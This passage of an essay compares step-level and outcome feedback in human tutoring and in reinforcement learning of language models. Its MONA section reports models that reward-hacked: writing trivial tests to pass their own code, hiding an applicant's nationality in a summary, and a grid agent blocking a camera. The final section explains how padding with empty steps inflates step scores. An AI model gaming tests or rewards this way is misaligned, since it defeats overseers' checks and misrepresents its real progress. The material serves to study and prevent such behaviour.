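Developers could let the position of the cuts depend on the text. When Guo and colleagues compared three ways of dividing GSM8K solutions, cutting according to the model's uncertainty used the least sampling and gave better results than cutting at line breaks or into equal lengths. Zheng and colleagues suggest training models to mark the boundaries of their own steps, or scoring the same work at several levels of detail at once. Uncertainty is a sensible guide to where the chance of success might change, but cutting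 there may not give a person or reward model a complete thought.

### How false alarms add up

Finer checking also means more checks, each of which can be wrong. If a checker wrongly flags a sound step with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent, then the chance that it flags a flawless solution of *n* steps at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Steps in a flawless solution | *q* = 2% | *q* = 0.5% | *q* = 0.1% |
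|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 10% |

Dividing each of ten steps into three would raise the chance of at least one checking error from 18% to 45% if the error rate per check stayed at 2%. Smaller steps may be easier to judge, but the error rate per check would have to fall to about 0.7% to keep that chance at 18%.

False alarms can outnumber real errors. If 100 of 1,000 fifty-step solutions contain a mistake, a checker that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of correct steps would also flag about 570 of the 900 flawless solutions. Someone would then have to examine every flagged solution to find the roughly 15% that contain a mistake.

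A checker's mistakes tend to cluster. If it misreads a symbol, it may flag every line that contains the symbol, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer solutions. In the extreme case, where it flags either every step of a flawless solution or none, it would wrongly flag only 2% of flawless solutions, whatever their length. Real checkers probably fall between these extremes.

The damage depends on how a developer uses the results. If the developer rewarded an answer only when every step passed, 64% of flawless fifty-step solutions would go unrewarded. Multiplying step scores has a similar bias against length. A flawless fifty-step solution that scores 0.98 on each step gets 0.36 overall, while a ten-step solution with nine scores of 0.98 and one of 0.5 gets 0.42. This bias matters much less if the candidate solutions are about the same length.

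### How accurately checkers find the first mistake

ProcessBench, a test published in 2024, measures how well a checker finds the first wrong step in a maths solution, or recognises that there isn't one. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones, so flagging everything or nothing earns a low score. PRMBench, from 2025, has about 80,000 labelled steps and tests for a wider range of flaws. Zheng and colleagues list results on both tests, including these:

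| Checker | ProcessBench, grade-school problems | ProcessBench, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | ProcessBench average | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| ActPRM-X | 82.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 68.8 |

The first three are process reward models, and the last two are general models from OpenAI. All five were less accurate on harder problems. The reasoning model o1-mini was well ahead on ProcessBench but had almost no advantage on PRMBench, so a model that is good at finding the first error isn't necessarily good at recognising other flaws. These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and the best current checkers are very likely more accurate.

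Still, a high score on short solutions can imply many false alarms on long ones. ProcessBench solutions average about seven steps. If o1-mini passed 87.9% of flawless solutions, the same figure as its overall score, its false-alarm rate would be about 1.8% per step. At that rate, it would flag about 60% of flawless fifty-step solutions.

Accuracy on a fixed test may also overstate how useful a checker is in training. Zheng and colleagues note that a model searching for solutions, or still learning, makes errors unlike those in the checker's training data. They recommend testing checkers on the work of the model they will supervise, and giving more weight to whether a checker recognises when it is unsure.

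### Checking only the steps that matter

Many steps in a long attempt barely affect the result. Checking only a few important ones would take less work and give fewer chances for false alarms, provided that someone can tell which ones they are.

Where a tutor uses finer interaction can make a large difference. Researchers first had 64 students use Cordillera, the dialogue tutor, which chose at random between asking for a step and supplying it. They then used reinforcement learning on the results to find better rules for choosing. VanLehn reports that 29 students taught with the new rules gained 0.84 standard deviations more than the first 64. The tutor and its dialogue were the same, but the groups took part at different times, so other differences between them may have contributed.

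*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Its method, PROVER, starts with eight attempts at the same task. If one to three succeed, a separate language model compares one success with the failures. It then picks a stretch of at most four turns that may have made the difference.

PROVER bases the reward on the agent's measured success rate rather than on that model's judgment. It restores the environment to its state just before and just after the chosen stretch, and has the agent finish the task eight times from each point. If the agent succeeds in two of the eight runs from before the stretch and six of the eight from after it, the stretch earns a bonus of 0.5 on top of its ordinary GRPO advantage. If the success rate doesn't rise, the stretch earns no bonus.

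Jung and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on simulated household tasks, online shopping and questions that require searching. The table gives average success rates across the three.

| Training method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match PROVER's sampling | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, boundaries set in advance | 50.5% | 60.6% |
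| A language model scores individual actions | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

PROVER improved on GRPO by 5.4 points (about 10% in relative terms) for the smaller model and 4.3 points (about 7%) for the larger one. Extra attempts without finer credit didn't help. Checking many boundaries along each successful attempt did worse than ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and barely better for the larger one.

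The choice of stretch accounts for the whole gain. When Jung and colleagues had PROVER choose stretches at random but test them the same way, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. On the search questions, only 19.5% of random stretches raised the measured success rate, compared with 62.5% of those the language model chose. A more capable language model did not choose better, as the full GPT-5.4 led to an average of 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4 mini.

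PROVER's overhead was moderate. For the larger model, it generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, though each update took 62% longer on the search questions because the agent had to return to earlier states and wait for the other model's choice.

With only eight runs from each point, luck still has a large effect on the comparison. If the agent's chance of success is 30% both before and after a stretch, the second set of runs will come out ahead about 39% of the time, and the stretch will earn a bonus despite making no difference. The reported gains may also be partly luck, because Jung and colleagues measured the variation between repeated tests of a trained model, not between repeated training runs.

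## How step feedback limits what the learner tries

A tutor that corrects a wrong step immediately stops the student from continuing with it. The student might otherwise have noticed and repaired the mistake, or shown that an odd-looking step led to the answer. Early correction can therefore reduce learning, because students get no practice at catching their own errors and they stop trying routes that the tutor doesn't recognise.

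### Students who never catch their own mistakes

Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, taught beginners to write short expressions in the programming language LISP. On the first day, a tutoring program commented on each error, either as soon as the student entered a wrong function or after they completed the expression. On the second day, the students solved new problems without comments.

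In the first experiment, students who got immediate feedback finished the training problems in about 40% less time than the delayed-feedback group and did as well the next day. But the delayed group had hardly had a chance to correct themselves, because the program commented as soon as they completed an expression. Its editor also made changes tedious by deleting a function's arguments along with the function. These students caught only 7% of their errors before the program pointed them out.

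For the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson built a better editor and held the comments until the student submitted the solution. The delayed group now caught 37% of its errors during training. On the test, it made half as many errors as the immediate group. A third experiment, which mixed the training and test conditions of the first two, gave a similar result.

| Test on the second day | Errors, immediate | Errors, delayed | Self-corrected, immediate | Self-corrected, delayed |
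|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 21 | 23 | 13% | 17% |
| Experiment 2 | 45 | 22 | 30% | 45% |
| Experiment 3 | 34 | 18 | 14% | 34% |

In the second experiment, students who got immediate feedback finished training about five minutes sooner but took almost ten minutes longer on the test, so the feedback saved no time overall.

The samples were small, with 32 students in each of the last two experiments. In the third experiment, Schooler and Anderson dropped one very slow student from the delayed group. The delayed students had also practiced revising their work in the editor more. To allow for that, Schooler and Anderson looked at the first step of each solution, where skill with the editor should matter least. The delayed group spent longer on it, 425 seconds in total compared with 345, and made somewhat fewer errors, which suggests they were planning more.

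One student, RM, thought aloud as he worked with immediate feedback. He needed the second item of the list (q a r s). To get it, he had to take the tail of the list, which leaves (a r s), and then the head of that. LISP puts the last operation first, so the expression is (head (tail y)), where y is the list. RM had the right plan but typed "tail" first. The program's feedback gave "head" as the expected entry, so he typed that without knowing why, and soon lost track of his plan. When the program later prompted him for the other half, he said, "So since it wants tail, I'll give it tail." He worked out why the expression was right only once it was nearly finished. After that he used the same construction without error.

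Schooler and Anderson think that reading and acting on a comment pushes the student's plan out of working memory. RM recovered because he stopped to think, but he could easily have finished the problem by doing as he was told.

The delayed group in these experiments still received feedback on steps, but later. The program named the wrong function or the one that should have replaced it. The results therefore support letting students finish before marking their steps, but they don't support marking only the answer.

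### When immediate feedback did no harm

Other experiments with the same family of tutors found no such damage. In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) gave 55 students in a programming class one of four versions of the Lisp Tutor for two lessons. One version interrupted at each error, deleted it and made the student try again. Another put doubtful code in bold but let the student carry on, a third checked the code only on request, and the last gave no help.

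| Version | Score on a paper test | Minutes per exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts at each error | 55% | 4.6 |
| Flags errors | 75% | 3.9 |
| Checks on request | 75% | 4.5 |
| No help | 70% | 4.5 |

The interrupted group scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. The groups were also badly matched because some students had dropped out or missed the test. With only about 14 students per group, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable harm or benefit from interruption.

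A later experiment gave a clearer result on speed. In *Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring* (2001), Corbett and Anderson compared the same four kinds of feedback in the ACT Programming Tutor. Students who had to correct each error immediately finished fastest, but the three groups that had help from the tutor did equally well on the tests. Delayed feedback may teach students a useful skill in finding errors, but these tests didn't detect one.

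Feedback may also help students judge their own learning. In the 1990 study, students without a tutor found the exercises easiest and thought they had learned the most, perhaps because students who are not corrected assume they are doing well. Their ratings of how well they had learned correlated only weakly with their scores (0.24, compared with 0.52 for students the program interrupted).

Research outside programming is just as mixed. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning From Feedback*, counted 39 studies of how feedback timing affects long-term retention. Delayed feedback was significantly better in 16, immediate feedback in 12, and neither in 11. This count ignores effect sizes, but it makes a general rule about timing hard to defend.

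### Errors that students have time to notice

In *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005), Mathan and Koedinger argue that the debate over feedback timing should be about the model of good performance that a tutor compares the student with. Most tutors use an expert who makes no errors. Mathan and Koedinger used an "intelligent novice" who makes reasonable mistakes but then notices and fixes them.

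They tested the idea with spreadsheet formulas. Suppose cell B1 holds an hourly wage and column A lists the hours each employee worked. A student who writes =A3*B1 gets the right pay for the first employee. But when the student copies the formula down a row, the spreadsheet changes B1 to B2, and the second result is wrong. The student should have written $B$1, which stays fixed. A tutor based on an expert rejects the first formula at once. The intelligent-novice tutor lets the student copy it and see the strange numbers. If the student tries to move on without fixing the formula, the tutor helps the student find and correct the error.

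Students who used the intelligent-novice tutor learned more, including on problems unlike those they had practised. The tutor still gave feedback on their steps as soon as they left the path a competent novice would take, but that path included making a mistake and noticing its consequences.

A study of human tutors also suggests that being stuck is useful. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring. It compared moments when students learned a principle with moments when they had the opportunity but didn't. Students seldom learned unless they had reached an impasse, meaning that they were stuck, had made an error or were unsure. Without one, even a good explanation usually had no effect. The researchers only observed impasses, so the study can't show that adding more would help. An impasse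 may partly be a sign that the student is working on something new and paying attention.

Tutors who prompt too much can easily prevent impasses. VanLehn writes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that novice tutors sometimes do this, and their students make fewer errors but also learn less. Good tutors rarely let an error run just so that the student can practise finding it, but they often give the student a chance to fix it quickly by pausing or asking a question instead of saying "wrong". In one study that VanLehn cites, tutors directly acknowledged errors only 24% of the time. In another, they followed up 95% of the errors that students didn't catch immediately.

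Productive failure goes further and delays the teaching itself. Students first try a problem they haven't learned to solve, usually fail, and then receive instruction. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons between this order and teaching first, drawn from 53 studies. Problem solving first had an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations, and the advantage was larger when the lesson closely followed the principles of productive failure. For children in second to fifth grade, though, teaching first worked better. An adjustment for publication bias raised the average to 0.87. Such adjustments normally lower an estimate, so this figure is hard to trust.

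These studies varied whether teaching or practice came first, and all students eventually got a full explanation. They did not vary the granularity of feedback. They show that a period without correction can be worthwhile if good instruction follows it. A model trained only on outcomes also has to work through problems without guidance, but it gets no explanation afterward.

### Routes that the tutor doesn't recognise

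Early correction also holds back students whose work is right but unusual. The Lisp Tutor could recognise only one or a few near-optimal solutions to each exercise. The standard version made students type their code in a fixed order and stopped them whenever they departed from these solutions, so they could not find out whether another approach would work.

The version that flagged errors accepted any final code that ran correctly, and students knew that code flagged in bold might be fine. Even so, they immediately corrected 58% of what Corbett and Anderson counted as errors, and 76% after at most one more operation. Many of those corrections were no doubt sensible, but a student can't tell from bold type whether the code is wrong or the program just doesn't recognize it, and the easiest response in either case is to change it.

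Finer feedback doesn't have to restrict the student's route this much. Andes accepts any true equation, and *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* describes tutors that accept a range of solution paths and adapt their hints to the one the student has chosen. The grain of feedback and the number of acceptable routes are separate design choices, but finer feedback tends to come with fewer routes because designers have to anticipate every route that a step-based tutor will accept. An answer-based tutor accepts any route to the right answer without that work.

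Teaching can narrow exploration even when nobody corrects anything. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a toy with four functions, one of which was to squeak when someone pulled a tube. For some children, an adult announced that she would show them how the toy worked and then made it squeak. For others, she made it squeak as if by accident, broke off the lesson partway through, or didn't demonstrate the squeak at all. Children who got the complete lesson mostly kept making the toy squeak, while the others explored more widely and found more of its functions.

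Bonawitz and colleagues regard the children's response as reasonable, because a teacher who knows a toy and shows only one function gives the child some evidence that there are no others. Children explored less even after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. The experiment covered only one play session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of correction over months of schoolwork. But it suggests that a learner may treat a trusted tutor's silence about other routes as evidence that there are none.

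### Pyrenees, a tutor that allowed only one strategy

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a tutor that left students very little freedom. Andes lets students work in whatever order they like and teaches no general strategy, and VanLehn remarks that its users tend to copy examples. Pyrenees required them to work backwards from the unknown quantity:

1. Choose a quantity to find.
2. Choose a principle that contains it.
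3. Write the equation that the principle gives.
4. Add any other unknowns in that equation to the list of quantities to find, and repeat until the list is empty.

Suppose that 40% of the apples in a basket have worms, 25% are rotten, and the two are independent. To find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, a student would start with the rule for independent events, P(worm and no rot) = P(worm) × P(no rot). P(no rot) is unknown, so the student adds it to the list of quantities to find. The rule for complements gives P(no rot) = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Nothing else is unknown, so the answer is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

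Physics teachers had refused to teach this method, which is tedious and which neither experts nor novices use by choice. Yet students who learned probability with Pyrenees scored 1.17 standard deviations higher than those who used Andes. Both groups then studied physics with Andes, which did not require the method. The Pyrenees students led by 0.69 standard deviations on the physics pretest, taken after some introductory study, and by 1.28 at the end.

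A restriction in one subject thus helped students in another after it was lifted. The advantage is about three times as large as the 0.4 that separated step-based from answer-based tutoring in VanLehn's direct comparisons. However, Pyrenees both removed freedom and taught a method that Andes didn't teach, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The method seems the more likely cause, because it directs attention to the principles and gives a stuck student something to do next. It is also tedious, so some students may have needed to be forced to learn it. A tutor that forced students through an arbitrary sequence of steps would probably not have the same effect.

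### How step rewards treat repairs and unusual solutions

A model in reinforcement learning, like the delayed group, usually receives its score only after the rollout is complete, so it has a chance to correct its mistakes first. Whether it learns to do so depends on how the developer combines the step scores.

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of success, makes an error that lowers it to 0.2, repairs the error, which restores it to 0.6, and then gets the right answer. If the credit for each step is the change in the chance of success, the error gets −0.4, the repair +0.4 and the remaining steps +0.4 in total. The model learns both to avoid the error and to repair it.

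When the scores for each step's correctness are multiplied, one very low score drags down the whole product, and no later repair can raise it. A solution that recovers from an error scores almost the same as one that fails because of it, so the model gets little extra reward for recovering. Rewarding an answer only if every step is correct has the same effect, unless the checker ignores errors that the model later withdraws.

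Rewards tied to a reference solution create the second problem because they penalise valid routes that differ from it. Suppose someone buys five pens at £3 each and five notebooks at £2 each. The reference solution calculates 5 × 3 = 15, 5 × 2 = 10 and 15 + 10 = 25. A model could instead add the prices, 3 + 2 = 5, and multiply by five to get 25. This route is shorter and equally valid, but none of its calculations appears in the reference.

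Suppose a model makes eight attempts, six of which follow the reference and two of which take the short route. If the reward is the share of matching calculations, the six get 1 and the two get 0. GRPO gives the six an advantage of +0.58 and the two −1.73, so the update pushes the model away from a correct solution. Outcome supervision would give all eight the same reward, so the update would not push the model toward or away from either route.

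A good process reward model accepts any sound step, not just those in a single reference solution. But because it learned from examples, it may be less confident about steps unlike those it has seen. If it gives familiar steps 0.95 and equally correct but unusual steps 0.7, the product of five scores is 0.77 for familiar steps and 0.17 for unusual ones. As the model in training produces fewer unusual solutions, the developer has fewer chances to discover that the reward model scores them too low.

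Some step rewards encourage exploration instead. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, scored each step by how much it raised the chance of success for a second model that took over from that point. A useful first move can then earn credit even if the model in training would seldom manage to finish from there. Reinforcement learning with these rewards was over 6% more accurate than with an outcome reward model and needed about a fifth as much data. The reward doesn't depend on whether a step resembles a known solution, so unusual approaches can also earn credit.

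### Outcome rewards narrow the search too

Outcome supervision treats every correct route alike, but it still tends to favour the one that the model already uses most. In a simplified version of the training update, the model has a preference score for each route, and one update changes that score by

change = *p* × (*R* − average reward)

where *p* is how often the model takes the route and *R* is the route's reward. Suppose the model uses a common correct route 40% of the time and a rare correct route 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so the common route's score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the rare route's by only 0.05. Both are equally correct, but the update sees the common one four times as often.

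After five such updates, the model takes the common route 76% of the time and the rare one slightly less than 10%. Its success rate has risen from 50% to 86%, while the ratio of common to rare has risen from 4:1 to 8:1. Sampling puts very rare routes at a further disadvantage. A route the model takes 1% of the time doesn't appear in 85% of groups of 16 attempts, so GRPO can't reward it in those groups.

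Researchers often look for this narrowing by comparing a model's success with one attempt and with many. They use pass@*k*, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training with outcome rewards. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts, sometimes hundreds. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but they failed on some problems that the original models could solve with enough attempts.

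Part of that result could come from lucky guesses, since a model that tries enough answers will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning. But Yue and colleagues checked a sample of solutions by hand and found that many of the untrained models' successes on hard problems involved valid reasoning.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that as a model settled on answers to problems it could solve, it also produced fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved, where variety is most useful. They added a bonus for answers that had rarely come up before, which improved accuracy and kept more of the variety. The bonus depends only on final answers, so it doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching the same answer.

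This narrowing can be avoided. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks, with measures to keep its outputs varied. The trained model beat the original even when both had many attempts at each problem, and it solved some problems the original never did. The range of tasks and the methods for keeping outputs varied may matter more than the choice between outcome and step rewards.

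None of these three experiments compared how outcome rewards and step rewards affect variety, so they don't show which narrows the search more. The arithmetic suggests that the two rewards narrow it in different ways. Under outcome rewards, a correct but rare route becomes less likely because the model seldom samples it, while a reference-based step reward trains the model away from that route. A developer can slow the first effect by sampling more attempts or rewarding novelty, but more samples only make the second effect more consistent.

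### MONA and deliberate narrowing

An overseer who worries about what a capable system might discover may want step feedback to rule out some routes, though the discussion so far has treated lost routes as a drawback. A plan that earns high reward in a way nobody foresaw may be a brilliant solution, or it may be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

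Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a training method for this problem in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the task ends at step *T*, then

ordinary credit for action *t* = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

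MONA credit for action *t* = *r*ₜ + approval of action *t*

The approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the whole task, made without waiting to see what it leads to. The overseer can look far ahead, which makes the approval "non-myopic", but the optimisation never credits later rewards to earlier actions. A model therefore has no incentive to take an action just to make a later reward easier to get, unless the overseer also thinks the action is a good idea.

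In one two-step test environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, and the final reward depends on whether the code passes the model's own tests. Suppose its code would have a 0.4 chance of passing thorough tests and would always pass trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests, because their expected reward is 1.0 rather than 0.4. Under MONA, the later result doesn't affect the model's reward for writing the tests. If an overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests, and then learns separately to write code that passes them.

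Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in training. The ordinary model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose without a matching improvement in the code. MONA prevented this, even though nobody had told the overseer to look for that trick.

In the second environment, a model had to summarise a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. The reward favoured decisions that were biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary and use it when making the decision. With MONA, the reward for the decision was not credited to the summary, so the model had no incentive to hide anything there.

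The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to deliver one box, and a camera ended the task once it detected a box in the hole. The agent was rewarded for every box, so with ordinary training it learned to block the camera with one box and then deliver more. The MONA agent delivered one box without blocking the camera, because blocking it increases only later rewards and the overseer saw no value in it.

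In each case MONA gave up some measured reward, which is what the designers wanted, because the extra reward came from cheating. The loss would matter if the unforeseen plan were good. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. An overseer who had to approve moves without seeing how the game went would probably have rated it poorly. MONA can still teach a model to do things the overseer couldn't do unaided, but only if the overseer can recognise them as promising before seeing the results.

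The overseer also has to keep approval separate from results. If the overseer sees that summaries of a certain style lead to high rewards, and starts approving that style without understanding why it works, the later reward influences approval again. The protection weakens in the same way if the overseer relies on a model trained to predict final outcomes.

The protection MONA gives also depends on how much work counts as one action. If the developer treats writing the tests and writing the code as a single action, the model can write trivial tests and pass them, and all the reward counts as immediate. Smaller actions block more multi-step tricks, but they require more judgments from the overseer and rule out more plans whose value appears only later.

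## How students and AI models exploit step-level checks

A student can learn algebra from a tutor's marks on each step, but can also learn how to get the tutor to accept a step. Some students complete whole problems this way without understanding them. Models in training can likewise raise their step scores without getting better at the task.

### Two ways to get past a tutor

Education researchers call this behaviour "gaming the system", which means making progress by exploiting regularities in a tutor's feedback or help instead of thinking about the material. In *Gaming the System*, the education researcher Ryan Baker traces the first report to 1973, when students used tutoring programs by teletype. Some researchers earlier called it "sleazing", a term that came from a high-school student.

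Students mostly use two tactics. They ask for hints in quick succession, without reading them, until the bottom-out hint gives the answer. For example, a student solving 3x + 2 = 20 can click past the advice to get x by itself and copy 3x = 20 − 2. Students also guess systematically, entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticking each box in a multiple-choice question, until the tutor accepts something.

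Marking each step helps students find their mistakes faster, whether they want to understand them or just guess again. Suppose a problem has five steps with four options each. A student who has to submit all five choices together could need up to 4⁵ = 1,024 tries to guess the answer. If the tutor marks each choice separately, the student needs at most 20.

### Whether gaming reduces learning

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during a two-period lesson on scatterplots with a step-based tutor, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. The observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in a preset order, and noted what the student was doing.

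Students spent only 3% of the time gaming, compared with 11% chatting about other things, but gaming was more strongly associated with lower posttest scores. The correlation with posttest score was −0.38 for gaming and −0.19 for chatting, and the correlation for chatting was not statistically significant. The correlation for gaming was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for pretest scores and general achievement in the course.

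The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the posttest, compared with 78% for the 53 whom nobody saw gaming. But those eight had also averaged only 8% on the pretest, compared with 49% for the 53. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with the 24 non-gaming students whose pretest scores were just as low. Those 24 averaged 7% on the pretest and 68% on the posttest.

The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight students in one group it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Students with equal pretest scores may also differ in other ways that affect both gaming and learning, such as how easily they give up. The sorting of students into groups was also rough. Observers saw each student about eight times, so a single 20-second observation could put someone in the high-gaming group.

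*Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, a later study of 102 students in the same kind of lesson, found a similar link. Baker, Roll and colleagues used a program to detect gaming in the tutor's logs and classify it as harmful or harmless. Only harmful gaming was associated with lower posttest scores. Some students who rush to the last hint may be using it as a worked example, which can be a sensible way to study.

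*The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the opportunity to game causes harm by varying that opportunity in a randomised trial. The 779 students practised algebra over nine half-hour sessions. One group could ask for three hints on each problem, the last of which gave the full solution, and could keep answering until the program accepted an answer. The other group had one try at each problem and saw marks and hints only after finishing the whole set, so they could not copy the answer from a hint or guess until they were right.

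Only students with immediate feedback could game the system, which made it hard to compare similar students across the two groups. The researchers used that group's logs to work out how gaming related to earlier test scores, attitudes to maths and other background information. They then estimated how much each student in the delayed group would have gamed with immediate feedback.

| Tendency to game | Effect of immediate feedback on the algebra test, in standard deviations |
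|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +0.18 |
| Second quarter | +0.09 |
| Third quarter | +0.03 |
| Highest quarter | −0.02 |

Immediate feedback thus seems to have helped the students least inclined to game but not those most inclined to. The estimates are uncertain, though. Under the model, there is a 93% probability that the benefit shrinks as the tendency to game rises. The difference of 0.20 between the top and bottom rows has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true difference could be zero or twice as large.

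Students prone to gaming scored well below their classmates even in the delayed group, where they had no chance to game, which suggests that gaming is partly a symptom of other difficulties. The trial varied when feedback came and whether students could try again, but each mark still covered a whole short problem, so the trial provides little evidence about feedback granularity itself. It does show that a small average benefit, 0.06 in this case, can hide a useful benefit for some students and none for others. The same could be true of the school experiment by Borchers and colleagues, where students exploited hints most in the unit in which the tutor compared worst with paper.

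### Why students game

Students may put real effort into gaming, even though it looks like laziness. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked ten university students to think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor. The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming.

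| | Gaming clips | Other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words spoken | 105 | 74 |
| Student took in information, such as a hint | 46% | 24% |
| Student noticed an error | 26% | 19% |
| Student stated a plan | 21% | 27% |

The students were paying attention, but they seem to have been reacting to the tutor's messages more than working out what to do. Zhang and colleagues adopt the phrase "self-regulated non-learning" for this. Their evidence that students were paying attention is better than their evidence that students were mostly reacting. Reading hints aloud adds words without much thought, and the difference in planning (8 of 39 clips compared with 21 of 78) could easily be chance.

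Students may game a tutor partly because they have difficulty with the text. In *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming*, Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues examined data from 3,361 middle-school students and found that weaker readers gamed a maths tutor more (a correlation of −0.35 between predicted reading ability and gaming). Students also gamed more in lessons with a lot of text (19% of the time) than in other lessons (15%).

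In an experiment with 8,036 students, clearer text reduced gaming only among stronger readers. If hard text were the main reason students game, clearer text should have reduced gaming most among weaker readers. It still helped weaker readers in other ways, as they mastered the lesson at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time.

Gaming also varied with students' attitudes and lesson design. In the study of 102 students, those who gamed in the harmful way liked computers and the tutor slightly less than others did, with correlations of about −0.2. Khanna and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 22 lessons in which one group of lesson features, mostly involving unclear or abstract presentation, accounted for 29% of the variation in gaming.

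Designers have tried to block these tactics by removing the bottom-out hint or making students wait for it. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that this could start an arms race, with students finding new tricks and the obstacles hindering students who weren't gaming the system. In one study that Vanacore and colleagues describe, a ten-second delay and a request to use hints only when necessary reduced hint use among all students without improving their overall performance. Students gamed less and learned more with a more selective program, which gave them extra work on the material they had gamed their way past and showed an animated dog that looked pleased or frustrated depending on what they did.

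### Errors in the tutor's picture of the student

Gaming can also mislead a tutor about which problem to set next. Many tutors estimate the probability that a student knows a skill and update it after each answer. Suppose the estimate is 30%, a student who knows the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and one who doesn't guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

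0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

If practice also gives a student who doesn't know the skill a 10% chance of learning it, the estimate rises to 0.69. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.98. A student who copied all three answers from the last hint would appear to have mastered the skill.

Tutor designers can prevent this by counting only first attempts and treating a request for a hint as a failure. But if a student knows the skill and clicks through the hints to save time, the tutor's estimate of their mastery drops from 30% to 15% after one problem, and they get extra practice they don't need. Even a strict rule doesn't always hold a student back, because a tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move students on so that they don't fall behind the class.

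In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such behaviour would damage the estimates. They added simulated gaming to between 5% and 50% of the training data from two tutoring systems, trained three kinds of student model on it, and measured how well the models predicted which answers other students would get right.

Random errors, which simulated careless guessing, lowered this measure by an average of 15.2%. Simulated hint abuse lowered it by only 1.8%, and systematic guessing had almost no effect. The test data contained no simulated gaming, so the two smaller effects show only that a tutor can tolerate some gaming in its training data and still make good predictions about ordinary students. They don't show that its estimate for a student who copies from hints is right. The 15.2% drop is partly a product of the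 simulation, which at its most extreme corrupted far more of the data than the 3% to 5% of gaming that Baker and colleagues and Vanacore and colleagues observed.

Developers who track an AI model's progress by its step scores have a similar problem. If the scores rise, the model may be getting better at the task or only at earning high scores.

### How a model can farm step scores

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that follow an action, so if every sound step earns a positive reward, a model can raise its total by adding empty steps. Suppose a process reward model gives each of five sound steps a score of 0.9, for a total of 4.5. If the model in training adds five steps that only restate the question, and each also scores 0.9, the total doubles to 9.0. The table compares four ways of combining the scores.

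| Attempt | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| The same with five empty steps added | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
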